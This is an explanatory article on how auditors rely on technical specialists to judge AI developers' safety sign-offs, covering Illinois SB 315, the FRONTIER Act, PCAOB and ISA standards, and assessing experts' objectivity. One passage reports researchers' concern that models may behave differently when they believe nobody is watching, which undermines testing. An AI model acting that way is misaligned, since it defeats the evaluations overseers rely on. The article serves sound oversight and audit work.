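# How auditors use technical specialists to evaluate machine learning experts' safety sign-offs

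## What an expert safety sign-off is and why a generalist auditor cannot check it alone

An expert safety sign-off is a recorded conclusion by an AI developer's experts that a model, or a safeguard on a model, is safe enough for a stated step, usually public release. A developer may also want a sign-off before its staff start using a model, or before it loosens a restriction on one already in use. Most of the people who sign are machine learning researchers, who work with specialists such as virologists or computer security engineers when the concern is a particular hazard. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that before deciding whether to release a model, the developer tests it, fixes the problems found, and tests it again.

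After machine learning experts sign off on safety, an auditor tells a board, a regulator or the public whether they can rely on the sign-off. Most auditors know a lot about evidence and record-keeping but very little about machine learning. This gap became a practical problem in 2026, when Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers and six technology companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

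### What a sign-off asserts

This sign-off is invented and shorter than any real one: "The model solved 3 of 50 tasks in our bioweapons test, outside users will not get much more out of it than we did, and the remaining risk is acceptable for release."

The score of 3 out of 50 is a recorded test result, so an auditor can check it by counting the solved tasks in the logs and asking someone to rerun the test.

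The sign-off depends mostly on its claim about outside users, which is an assumption about attackers. Auditors call this a significant assumption, meaning one that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. The model's score of 3 out of 50 could have two explanations. Its successes may have been partly luck, with a 6% chance at any task on any attempt. Somebody who tries the same task ten times would then have a chance of 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, of getting at least one working answer. Alternatively, the model may be able to do those 3 tasks and lack the knowledge for the other 47, in which case more attempts would not help. To tell which explanation is right, somebody has to know how many attempts the developer allowed, how it set the model up, and how hard its staff worked to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation.

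Other sign-offs assume something about the model itself, typically that it will behave in use as it did in the test. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can rely on this, and a generalist auditor has no way to judge who is right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. But Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

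The word "acceptable" expresses a judgment. Two competent experts can agree about every test and every attacker and still disagree about what is acceptable, because one wants a wider margin for error or values early release less.

### Whether the review took place, and whether it was right

An auditor can ask whether the review took place and whether its conclusion was sound, but the answer to one question does not settle the other. The file may show that the test ran before release, the named reviewers had the authority to sign, the dates agree, and somebody followed up every open comment. The conclusion may still be wrong because the 50 tasks were the wrong tasks. The reasoning may also be sound even if the file is sloppy.

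Generalist auditors are good at establishing that a review took place. They do this for loan approvals and drug trials, and the skill is still useful for AI. Judging whether the review's conclusion was sound is harder and requires a specialist.

### The auditor and the auditor's vocabulary

A generalist auditor is trained in evidence and in controls (the procedures a company uses to make sure it does what it has committed to do), but not in machine learning. An internal auditor works for the developer, outside the team under review, and normally reports to the board. An external auditor comes from another firm and is more independent, but usually has less access. Neither can follow the argument about ten attempts and 46% much beyond the arithmetic.

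The usual standard for an audit opinion is "sufficient appropriate evidence", which means enough relevant and reliable evidence to support the conclusion. The logs in the invented example are reliable evidence of the score, but they may be poor evidence about attackers. Their relevance depends on what the 50 tasks measure, and someone who doesn't know biology cannot tell whether a task represents a real step in making a weapon or only sounds alarming.

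Competence is knowledge, skill and ability in the particular kind of work under audit. A researcher who has trained large models for ten years may never have tried to break a model's safeguards, and so may not be competent to judge a test of them.

Objectivity and independence are easily confused. Objectivity is the ability to judge impartially every issue the work covers. Independence is freedom from the financial, employment and other ties that the rules forbid. Because the rules list these ties, an auditor can check for most of them in documents such as share registers and contracts. Objectivity can't be established by checking a list, since an academic who invented the test that the developer used may own no shares in any AI company and still find it hard to conclude that the test is useless.

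### The difficulty

The auditor signs the opinion and is responsible for it. An auditor who cannot test the reasoning behind a sign-off could simply trust the developer's experts, but then the audit only repeats their sign-off. The auditor could also decline to give an opinion, which is honest but helps nobody, or hire a specialist, a person or firm with the missing skill, to help obtain and weigh the evidence. Hiring a specialist is the sensible course, but the auditor must still decide whether the specialist is right, despite lacking the knowledge the specialist was hired to provide.

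Auditors have already had to evaluate expert work they cannot check alone, such as that of actuaries and property valuers. The profession's main rules for this are the 2018 amendments by the PCAOB (the US regulator of public-company auditors) to its auditing standards, and the international standard ISA 620.

An opinion on a safety sign-off requires an auditor's skills as well as a machine learning evaluator's. Outside evaluators already test models for developers, and for a narrow technical question it may well be better to let them work without a generalist. But the opinion also covers auditors' questions: who had authority to sign, whether the developer left out inconvenient results, and whether the safeguards in the file are the ones running in the product. Evaluators have also told NPR that their field has no standards for how they work with the companies they evaluate, or for what their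 reports include and leave out. So far, hardly anyone has combined the two kinds of skill for a living. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute describes "a profession that does not exist."

### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed that statute, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Malackowski and Malackowski note that both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature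 Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes these developers as companies that train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including help with a biological weapon.

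Law firms describe the audit's scope slightly differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, together with an assessment of the developer's internal controls. On either account this is a compliance audit. Part of the work is the easier job of establishing that a review took place, but the auditor may also have to answer technical questions. For example, if a developer's framework commits it to assess whether each model has a dangerous capability, the auditor has to decide whether a weak test counts as an assessment.

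Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This wording fits an audit firm that hires machine learning specialists, but it leaves open how the firm should judge them. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, a phrase that has a settled meaning for company accounts but very little meaning yet for testing a model's bioweapons risk.

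Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Cooley, 2026).

No other US state goes this far. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins classes this as a self-described commitment, not an audit mandate. California does have two laws that concern AI auditors. NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

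### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it sets out four layers of control:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats named specifically.
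2. An internal team determines whether those controls operate as intended and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company deals with identified problems.

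The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. It also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and imposes no duty to publish.

Even so, the external auditor's task under the Accord is in one respect more demanding than the one in Illinois, because the signatories have asked whether safety measures are sound. A company can comply with its own framework by installing a monitor that looks for misuse, but whether the monitor works depends on how much misuse it misses, and nobody can find that out by reading the file. The signatories have not specified who is qualified to judge soundness.

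### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill separates the two questions most clearly. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, provides for two reviews, each by a different kind of reviewer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The lighter review is a yearly compliance audit. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. The auditor would report whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would also have to meet a competence requirement worded almost the same as Illinois's.

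The heavier review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They would have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. Under the bill, mitigation must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This would make the word "acceptable" in the invented sign-off a legal test, and the organization would have to report on it at least every six months.

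Such a body could subcontract parts of the work to specialists but would remain "fully responsible" for the assessment. The bill would shield a licensed organization from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. But the organization could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the failure, recommended an adequate remedy, and could show that the developer had not carried it out. That defense would not be available to an organization that missed the failure because it relied on a mistaken specialist.

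OpenAI supports the independent-audit part of the bill but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill is not law, and its text is changing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the Illinois law among its targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the bill. She had not released the full text by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that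 she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would extend the audit rules to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a 1 December panel where a Utah legislator and the director of a privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. The third panelist, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, expected some movement but said lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard.

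## The auditing standards on specialists: the PCAOB's 2018 amendments and ISA 620

The PCAOB's standards on specialists apply to audits of US public companies. They cover work such as a petroleum engineer's estimate of oil reserves or an actuary's estimate of an insurer's future claims. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many other countries have adopted or copied.

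Neither body expects auditors to have the expertise of another profession, such as an actuary's. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for US audit firms, called this a "core principle" in a letter to the PCAOB (CAQ, 2017). The rules focus on steps an auditor can take without that expertise, such as looking into the specialist's background, agreeing on what the specialist will do, and comparing the findings with other evidence.

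### The PCAOB's rules before 2018

The PCAOB adopted its first standard on specialists, now numbered AS 1210, in 2003. It required auditors to check the specialist's qualifications, learn what the work involved, and consider any relationship between the specialist and the company. Before using the findings, auditors also had to understand the specialist's methods and assumptions, test the data the specialist had received, and decide whether the findings supported the figures in the accounts.

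These steps were sensible, but the rules grouped specialists badly. The PCAOB's *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018) gives two reasons. One is that AS 1210 applied in the same way to a specialist who worked for the company and to one whom the auditor had hired from outside, even though a company's property valuer helps produce the number in the accounts and the auditor's valuer helps check it. The equivalent for an AI safety sign-off would be to apply identical checks to the researcher who signed it and the researcher hired to challenge it.

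The other problem was in how auditors supervised the specialists they used. A valuer on the audit firm's staff came under AS 1201, a 2010 standard that ties the amount of supervision to the risk of a serious error in the accounts. An outside valuer hired for one audit did not, so the firm could end up supervising the same work less closely because a contractor did it.

### The PCAOB's rules now

The PCAOB's staff asked for views in May 2015, and the board proposed amendments to its auditing standards in June 2017. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019) reports 80 comment letters across the two rounds. The board adopted the amendments on 20 December 2018, and they apply to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

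The amended rules depend on whom the specialist works for. The table uses the three roles in the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) and adds the international standard for each.

| Whom the specialist works for | PCAOB rule | What the auditor does | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, as employee or contractor | AS 1105, Appendix A | Evaluates the specialist's data, significant assumptions and methods before using the work as evidence | ISA 500 |
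| The audit firm, as an employee | AS 1201, Appendix C | Supervises the specialist as a member of the audit team | ISA 620 |
| The audit firm, as an outside contractor | AS 1210 | Agrees the work with the specialist, then reviews and evaluates it | ISA 620 |

The auditor now has very similar duties toward employed and contracted specialists. In both cases the auditor explains the work to the specialist, coordinates it with the rest of the audit, and decides whether the result is sufficient appropriate evidence. The auditor does more checking when the specialist's work is more important or when there is a higher risk of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to someone reading the accounts.

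An audit firm must assess the independence of a specialist it employs, because that specialist belongs to the audit team, but it assesses only the objectivity of a contractor. This difference would matter a great deal in AI. A firm that employs a machine learning researcher must apply a stricter test than one that contracts the same researcher for a single project.

The PCAOB also excludes IT staff from AS 1210. It defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing, and it counts information technology as part of auditing. The current text of AS 1210, *Using the Work of an Auditor-Engaged Specialist*, instead applies the supervision rules in AS 1201 to IT staff, whether the audit firm employs them or hires them from outside.

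Anyone applying these rules to AI has to decide which side of that line a machine learning specialist falls on, and the sensible answer depends on the task. Checking that the safeguard described in the file is the one running in the product is close to ordinary IT auditing. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much more like estimating oil reserves, because audit training doesn't prepare anyone to do it.

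### ISA 620 and ISA 500

ISA 620 covers both the audit firm's own experts and those it hires from outside. Its main requirements are in paragraphs 7 to 13, and Australia's version, AUASB's *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2021), carries them over from the international text. An auditor following them must:

- decide whether the audit needs an expert from another field (paragraph 7);
- fit the amount of checking to the subject, the risk, the importance of the expert's work, any past experience with the expert, and whether the firm's quality system covers the expert (paragraph 8);
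- evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and ask an outside expert about interests and relationships that might threaten objectivity (paragraph 9);
- learn enough about the expert's field to set the work and to judge it (paragraph 10);
- agree the scope, roles, communication and confidentiality, in writing where appropriate (paragraph 11);
- evaluate the findings, along with any important assumptions, methods and source data (paragraph 12);
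- agree further work with the expert, or carry out other procedures, if the work is not adequate (paragraph 13).

"Capabilities" here means the ability to use one's competence in the circumstances of the job. An excellent evaluator who gets three days with a model may be competent to test it but lack the capability.

Paragraph 10 is the hardest of these for a generalist to meet when looking at a safety sign-off, and AS 1210 has no matching paragraph. Paragraph 10 doesn't require the auditor to be able to do the expert's work. In the invented sign-off, where a model solved 3 of 50 tasks in a bioweapons test, the auditor would not need to know how to run the test. But an auditor who doesn't know that the number of attempts changes what the score means won't think to ask the specialist about it, or notice if the specialist's report leaves it out.

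The AUASB explains at the start of the standard that an auditor who has followed it and found the expert's work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence, but remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. An auditor giving a clean opinion must not mention the expert in the report unless the law requires it. This rule suits audits of company accounts, where mentioning the expert might look like an attempt to share the blame, but it would suit a safety audit less well because readers will reasonably want to know who did the technical work.

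ISA 500 deals with experts who work for the company, whom the ISAs call management's experts. Such an expert cannot easily become the auditor's expert. The amended guidance to ISA 620 warns that if a proposed expert played a significant role in preparing the information under audit, it may be impossible to reduce the threat to their objectivity to an acceptable level (IAASB, 2026). A researcher who wrote a large part of a developer's risk report would be in this position.

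### The new ethics code and the IAASB's 2026 amendments

Accountants also follow a code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Some people had asked the board whether outside experts who contribute to an audit opinion should have to be independent, like the auditors. Outside experts do not work under the audit firm's direction, supervision and review, and the board decided against requiring independence, concluding that such rules would be "burdensome, inoperable and unenforceable."

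The board instead tightened the rules on objectivity. All 17 members approved the changes in December 2024, and IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) contains the final text. Under Section 390, an accountant who wants to use an outside expert in an audit or other assurance job must ask for information in writing about the expert's ties to the company.

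How much the accountant must ask for depends on the job. For the accounts of a "public interest entity", a category that includes listed companies, the list has fourteen items, among them loans, gifts, fees, lawsuits, past jobs and public statements in the company's favor. For assurance work on other subjects, which would include most safety audits, there are only three:

1. financial interests in the company held by the expert, the expert's immediate family or the expert's employer;
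2. actual or potential conflicts of interest;
3. previous or current engagements with the company.

The accountant must also consider asking about other ties, but whether to ask is left to the accountant's judgment. A machine learning specialist would have to disclose shares in the developer but might never be asked about years of publicly praising its safety work.

The board's January 2024 draft banned outright the use of an outside expert who was not competent, capable and objective. It drew 64 comment letters. Some respondents objected that small audit firms would struggle to get so much information from experts, who often have no system for tracking their own financial ties. Others thought the ban too crude, because auditors can often address a threat to objectivity.

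IESBA accepted the point about objectivity, but held that no safeguard can make up for a lack of competence or capability. The final code therefore gives examples of safeguards for objectivity only. The accountant might ask another qualified person to evaluate the expert's work, have the expert separate the work from the source of the conflict, or give the affected part to a different expert. The accountant must not use the work if the threat to objectivity is still too high, or if the accountant cannot determine whether the expert is competent, capable or objective.

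The IAASB then had to bring its own standards into line. Its April 2025 draft mostly added guidance and left paragraph 9 of ISA 620 unchanged, reasoning that the standard already implied a ban. ICAEW's *IAASB Proposed Narrow-Scope Amendments to Standards* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, repeated an earlier complaint that the ethics code made the assessment of experts "overly binary", when in practice auditors reassess an expert throughout the job and may be able to use part of a report. It said the draft left auditors unsure whether they could use safeguards at all, which might make them hesitate to hire experts, and that this would hurt small firms and fields with few experts most. ICAEW also doubted that extra guidance would change how auditors behave, and thought twelve months was too little time to prepare.

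The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators was among those who asked for more explicit requirements, and the IAASB largely agreed. All 16 of its members approved the final amendments, published in January 2026. A new paragraph, 9A, bars an auditor from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity faces threats that the auditor cannot eliminate or reduce to an acceptable level.

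Paragraph 9A addresses part of ICAEW's complaint by making clear that safeguards are allowed for objectivity. However, the IAASB kept the twelve-month timetable, and the change applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, the same date as the ethics code. For a company with a calendar financial year, the 2027 accounts are the first affected. The IAASB declined to add its own requirement for written information from experts because not every country's ethics rules contain one.

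ICAEW had wanted safeguards for competence as well, and the two boards were probably right to refuse. Closer supervision can't make up for a specialist's lack of knowledge, especially when the auditor knows even less. The rule still allows some flexibility, because the expert only has to be competent for the auditor's purpose. If a virologist knows nothing about elicitation, the auditor can ask the virologist only whether the tasks represent real steps toward a weapon, and find someone else to judge how the developer ran the test.

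### Where the two sets of rules differ on objectivity

The PCAOB and the international boards agree that an auditor should not use a specialist who isn't competent, but they differ over a competent specialist who has a tie to the company.

The PCAOB treats objectivity as a matter of degree. Under paragraph .11 of AS 1210, when a relationship with the company affects a specialist's objectivity, the auditor should either hire another specialist or do more work to evaluate the data, significant assumptions and methods. The less objective the specialist, the more evidence the auditor needs from this extra work. The auditor can still use a specialist with a low degree of objectivity, but should evaluate the work as if it came from the company's own specialist. There is some logic to this, since auditors may use the work of the company's employees, and a compromised outsider is arguably no worse.

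Under the revised ethics code and ISA 620, an auditor may use an expert only if the expert is sufficiently objective. Like the PCAOB's rules, these international rules recognize degrees of threat to objectivity and let the auditor respond to them. The main difference is that the international rules require the auditor to stop using an expert whose objectivity is too low, whereas the PCAOB's rules require only more checking.

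Suppose an auditor hires a biologist to assess the invented bioweapons test, then learns that she helped the developer write some of its 50 tasks. Under AS 1210, the auditor could keep using her but examine her methods and assumptions more closely. In the worst case, the auditor would give her report no more weight than one from the developer's own staff. Under the ethics code, the auditor would have to consider whether a safeguard could address the risk of her judging her own work. The auditor might have another biologist assess the tasks she helped write and keep her for the rest. If no other biologist was available and the threat to her objectivity remained too high, the auditor could not use her work.

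The PCAOB's approach keeps more specialists available, which helps in a field with few of them. But it assumes that the auditor can do the extra work. A financial auditor can usually do at least some of it, for example by comparing a valuer's assumed rents with market rents. A generalist who can't tell a good bioweapons task from a bad one can't correct for a biologist's bias by studying the tasks for longer. The generalist could recount the scores and check that the biologist had all the data, but neither check would reveal that she had judged her own questions too leniently.

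In practice, the auditor would need a second specialist under either set of rules. If nobody suitable is available, the international approach seems better for AI safety because a firm rule is easier to apply. AS 1210 should lead to the same refusal, since the auditor must still obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, but a generalist may not be able to tell that the extra checking failed. The drawback of the firm rule is that some audits will end without an opinion on the technical question.

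### What would govern an audit of a safety sign-off

AS 1210 and ISA 620 apply to AI safety only by analogy. They are rules for audits of financial statements, and a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release is not a figure in those statements. They therefore do not bind an auditor who is reviewing a safety sign-off.

The analogy still works for most of the steps. IESBA expressly includes experts from emerging fields, and lists the assessment of IT systems and cybersecurity among the work they may do. The analogy is weakest on how much checking is enough. A financial auditor can express material misstatement as a sum of money and plan the work around it. For a safety sign-off, somebody would first have to decide how wrong a risk estimate can be before it matters, and the auditing standards give no guidance on this.

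The closest international standard that would apply directly is ISAE 3000, which the IAASB wrote for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. Its requirements for experts are much like those of ISA 620, including the duty to understand the expert's field. The IAASB added the same ban on using unsuitable experts, as paragraph 52A, for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. If a firm used ISAE 3000 for an audit under the Illinois law, the ban would apply. But the law does not settle which standard to use, and an American accounting firm would more naturally use the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

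A developer could also ask for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant carries out a fixed list of checks, such as recounting the solved tasks in the logs, and reports the results without giving an opinion on safety. The IAASB added the same ban to ISRS 4400, the international standard for these engagements.

Internal auditors work under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, whatever the subject of the audit. Those who are also professional accountants may be subject to the ethics code too. Section 290 of the code applies when accountants use an outside expert in work for their employer, and it bans the use of unsuitable experts in nearly the same words. An AI developer's internal auditor could therefore be under a stricter rule on specialists than the firm that audits the developer's accounts under PCAOB standards.

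The accountants' code does not apply to machine learning evaluators who are not accountants. When an organization of such evaluators audits a developer, it must follow rules on its specialists' competence and objectivity only if a law, a contract or its own policy imposes them.

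## Evaluating the developer's own experts

An auditor deciding whether to rely on a safety sign-off starts with the people who wrote it. Appendix A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sets out a procedure for this. The auditor learns what the expert did and how the company manages that work, then assesses the expert's competence and how far the company can influence the expert's judgment. The auditor then evaluates the data, significant assumptions and methods behind the conclusion. To apply these steps to AI, an auditor must work out what each one means for a model test.

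### The process around the sign-off

The auditor first reads the expert's report and finds out which controls the company has over the expert's work. The PCAOB expects the auditor to consider whether the relevant controls are well designed and whether the company has implemented them. For a safety sign-off, the auditor would want to know who chose the test, who could overrule the experts, and who saw the results before the experts signed.

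Suppose a developer's policy requires a second team to challenge every sign-off. The auditor would read the policy and then look for the challenges in the files. If the second team objected to none of the last ten sign-offs, it probably isn't really challenging them, though all ten may have been excellent. A generalist can check this without knowing any machine learning.

The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, advises auditors to communicate with the company's expert as early as practicable and to consider whether management has authorized the expert to discuss the findings. Early contact is especially useful before a model is released, because if the auditor learns of a badly designed test only afterwards, people may already have misused the model.

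### Whether the expert is competent

The PCAOB lists three things to consider about an expert's knowledge, skill and ability: licenses and certificates, experience in the type of work, and reputation in the field. Licenses are of little help in assessing machine learning researchers because no professional body licenses people to judge whether a model is safe.

An expert's experience has to match the task closely. The PCAOB gives the example of a valuer who knows oil and gas reserves but not coal. Before accepting a sign-off on bioweapons risk, the auditor can list the judgments in it and ask which signatory was qualified to make each one. If five machine learning researchers signed it without consulting a biologist, nobody with the right background decided whether the test tasks represent real steps toward a weapon.

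The auditor can also interview the expert, read their published papers, and check how well their earlier work held up. Information from someone with no ties to the company or the expert is more persuasive than the expert's own account of their credentials, but such a person can be hard to find in a small field.

### How far the developer can influence the expert

Next the auditor asks whether the company can significantly affect the expert's judgments or findings. The PCAOB's examples of influence include the expert's reporting line, pay that depends on the outcome of the work, stock in the company, and family ties to management. An auditor who finds such influence may still use the expert's work but must examine it more closely.

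These rules cover anyone the company employs or engages, so an outside evaluator whom a developer hires to test a model is still the developer's expert, even if the evaluator has a strong reputation for independence.

The contract itself can be a source of influence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's description of its agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

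These terms restrict what Apollo can publish more than what it can conclude. An auditor using Apollo's work should ask for the unredacted report, because the published version may omit evidence needed to evaluate that work. The auditor should also ask about fees and contract renewal, since an evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a reason not to upset the developer.

### How much evidence the auditor needs

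The PCAOB gives four factors that determine how much evidence the auditor needs when evaluating the expert's work. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when:

1. the risk of material misstatement is higher, which for a sign-off means the risk that its conclusion is seriously wrong;
2. the expert's work matters more to the auditor's own conclusion;
3. the company has more ability to affect the expert's judgments;
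4. the expert has less knowledge, skill and ability in the field.

The PCAOB illustrates these factors with a petroleum engineer and an actuary. An oil and gas company employs an experienced engineer to help estimate its reserves, and uses the estimate in several parts of its accounts. The engineer reports to the chief financial officer, and a substantial portion of the engineer's pay depends on company earnings. The auditor has concluded that the risk of misstatement is high and that the engineer's work is significant. The auditor therefore needs more persuasive evidence, and should concentrate on the data, assumptions and methods that most affect the findings and that management could most easily influence. The PCAOB's inspection staff repeated the example in 2025 and added that the reporting line may also be a fraud risk.

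A manufacturer hires an outside actuary to calculate its pension obligation. The actuary has extensive experience and works for a highly regarded firm with many clients. Neither the actuary nor the firm has any other relationship with the manufacturer. The risk is high and the actuary's work is significant, but the auditor can check it less than if the actuary were less skilled or the manufacturer could influence the result.

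The engineer and the actuary are both experienced, so the two cases differ mainly in the company's influence over the expert. The engineer's pay rises with earnings, and a larger estimate of oil reserves usually raises earnings by lowering the yearly charge for using up the oil. The actuary has no such financial stake in the estimate they produce.

Under the PCAOB's approach, the auditor might need less evidence from any one company engineer if the company has several properties of similar risk and different qualified engineers study them. Those engineers would have to be outsiders without significant ties to the company, or employees whom its pay policies and reporting lines protect from management's influence.

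### A safety researcher with equity

Suppose the researcher who gave the hypothetical bioweapons sign-off holds equity in the developer and reports to the executive responsible for the launch. She is in much the same position as the engineer. Her equity may gain value if the model is released on time, which is also what the executive who decides on her promotion wants.

An expert who holds equity in the developer has an incentive to avoid delaying a release, but also some incentive to be careful, because a catastrophe would ruin the company. An auditor should not assume that the two cancel out. A delay would cost the expert something now, whereas a catastrophe is unlikely, might come years later, and might never be connected with her sign-off.

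The auditor can use the incentives of the developer's expert to decide what to check. The expert would find it hard to change the model's score of 3 out of 50, because it is in the logs. Without being dishonest, she could much more easily call a doubtful risk acceptable, or stop trying to draw out the model's abilities after one week, when a second might have raised the score.

The auditor can ask who decided when testing would stop. The AUASB also suggests comparing the expert's final report with the draft. If the team wrote in the draft that it could not rule out serious help to an attacker, but called such help unlikely in the final version, the auditor should find out why the conclusion changed.

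A developer can reduce its influence over its own experts. The AUASB's examples of safeguards include having the board formally appoint the expert and giving the expert direct access to the board. The developer could also keep the executive responsible for the launch out of decisions about the expert's pay.

Safety governance arrangements change, so the auditor has to check which ones were in force when the experts signed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 OpenAI put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, had left that post since the previous July. One-year terms might bring in fresh judgment, as OpenAI intended, but a leader who expects to return to an ordinary job under the same executives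 may be reluctant to block a launch.

Equity agreements can also influence what experts say after they leave. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024), OpenAI had a policy of canceling former employees' equity if they spoke out against the company, and dropped it in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said he had given up equity so he could criticize the company. An auditor should therefore check both the amount of an expert's equity and the conditions attached to it.

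### Why the auditor need not redo the work

Two commenters on the PCAOB's proposed amendments thought auditors might have to redo the expert's work, and one said most auditors would be unable to do that. The PCAOB responded by dropping the word "test" from the requirements except where they concern data that the company produced. It explained that the auditor need not repeat the work or check that it meets every technical standard in the expert's field. The auditor has to decide whether the work provides sufficient appropriate evidence for the conclusion.

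Repeating the work could also miss the most serious errors. If the 50 tasks have little to do with making a weapon, a second team that runs them will get about the same score, and the sign-off will be just as wrong.

This approach is harder to apply to AI than to company accounts. A financial auditor can compare the expert's method with accounting rules, and when those rules require a particular method, checking that the expert followed it is often enough. No such rules exist for measuring bioweapons risk. The auditor can compare the expert's test with the developer's own safety framework, but the framework may be vague or undemanding. A generalist will therefore need a specialist's help sooner than a financial auditor would. If the auditor brings in a specialist to evaluate the developer's expert, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* requires the auditor and specialist to coordinate their work so that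 it follows Appendix A.

### Data, assumptions and methods

A generalist can ask a useful question about each of the data, the significant assumptions and the method in the hypothetical sign-off. The data are the test logs. The assumptions are that elicitation was adequate and that the developer's testers resemble real attackers. The method is the design of the evaluation, including the choice of tasks, the scoring rules and the number of attempts.

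The auditor has to test whether company data are accurate and complete. This includes checking that the developer has disclosed every run of a test, because it may have run the test four times and reported one result. The auditor can compare the logs with a separate record, such as the bill for computing time, and ask about any missing run. A run may be missing because a server crashed, but if somebody discarded a run in which the model scored 9 out of 50, the auditor needs to know why.

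To test the expert's assumptions, an auditor can usefully ask, "What did outside users get your last model to do that your own tests had missed?" The AUASB suggests looking at how accurate an expert's past estimates were, and this question does the same for past sign-offs. If users got around the last model's safeguards in a day, after the developer's testers had failed for a month, the testers probably don't resemble real attackers. A record with no reported bypasses is weaker evidence, because successful attackers rarely report themselves.

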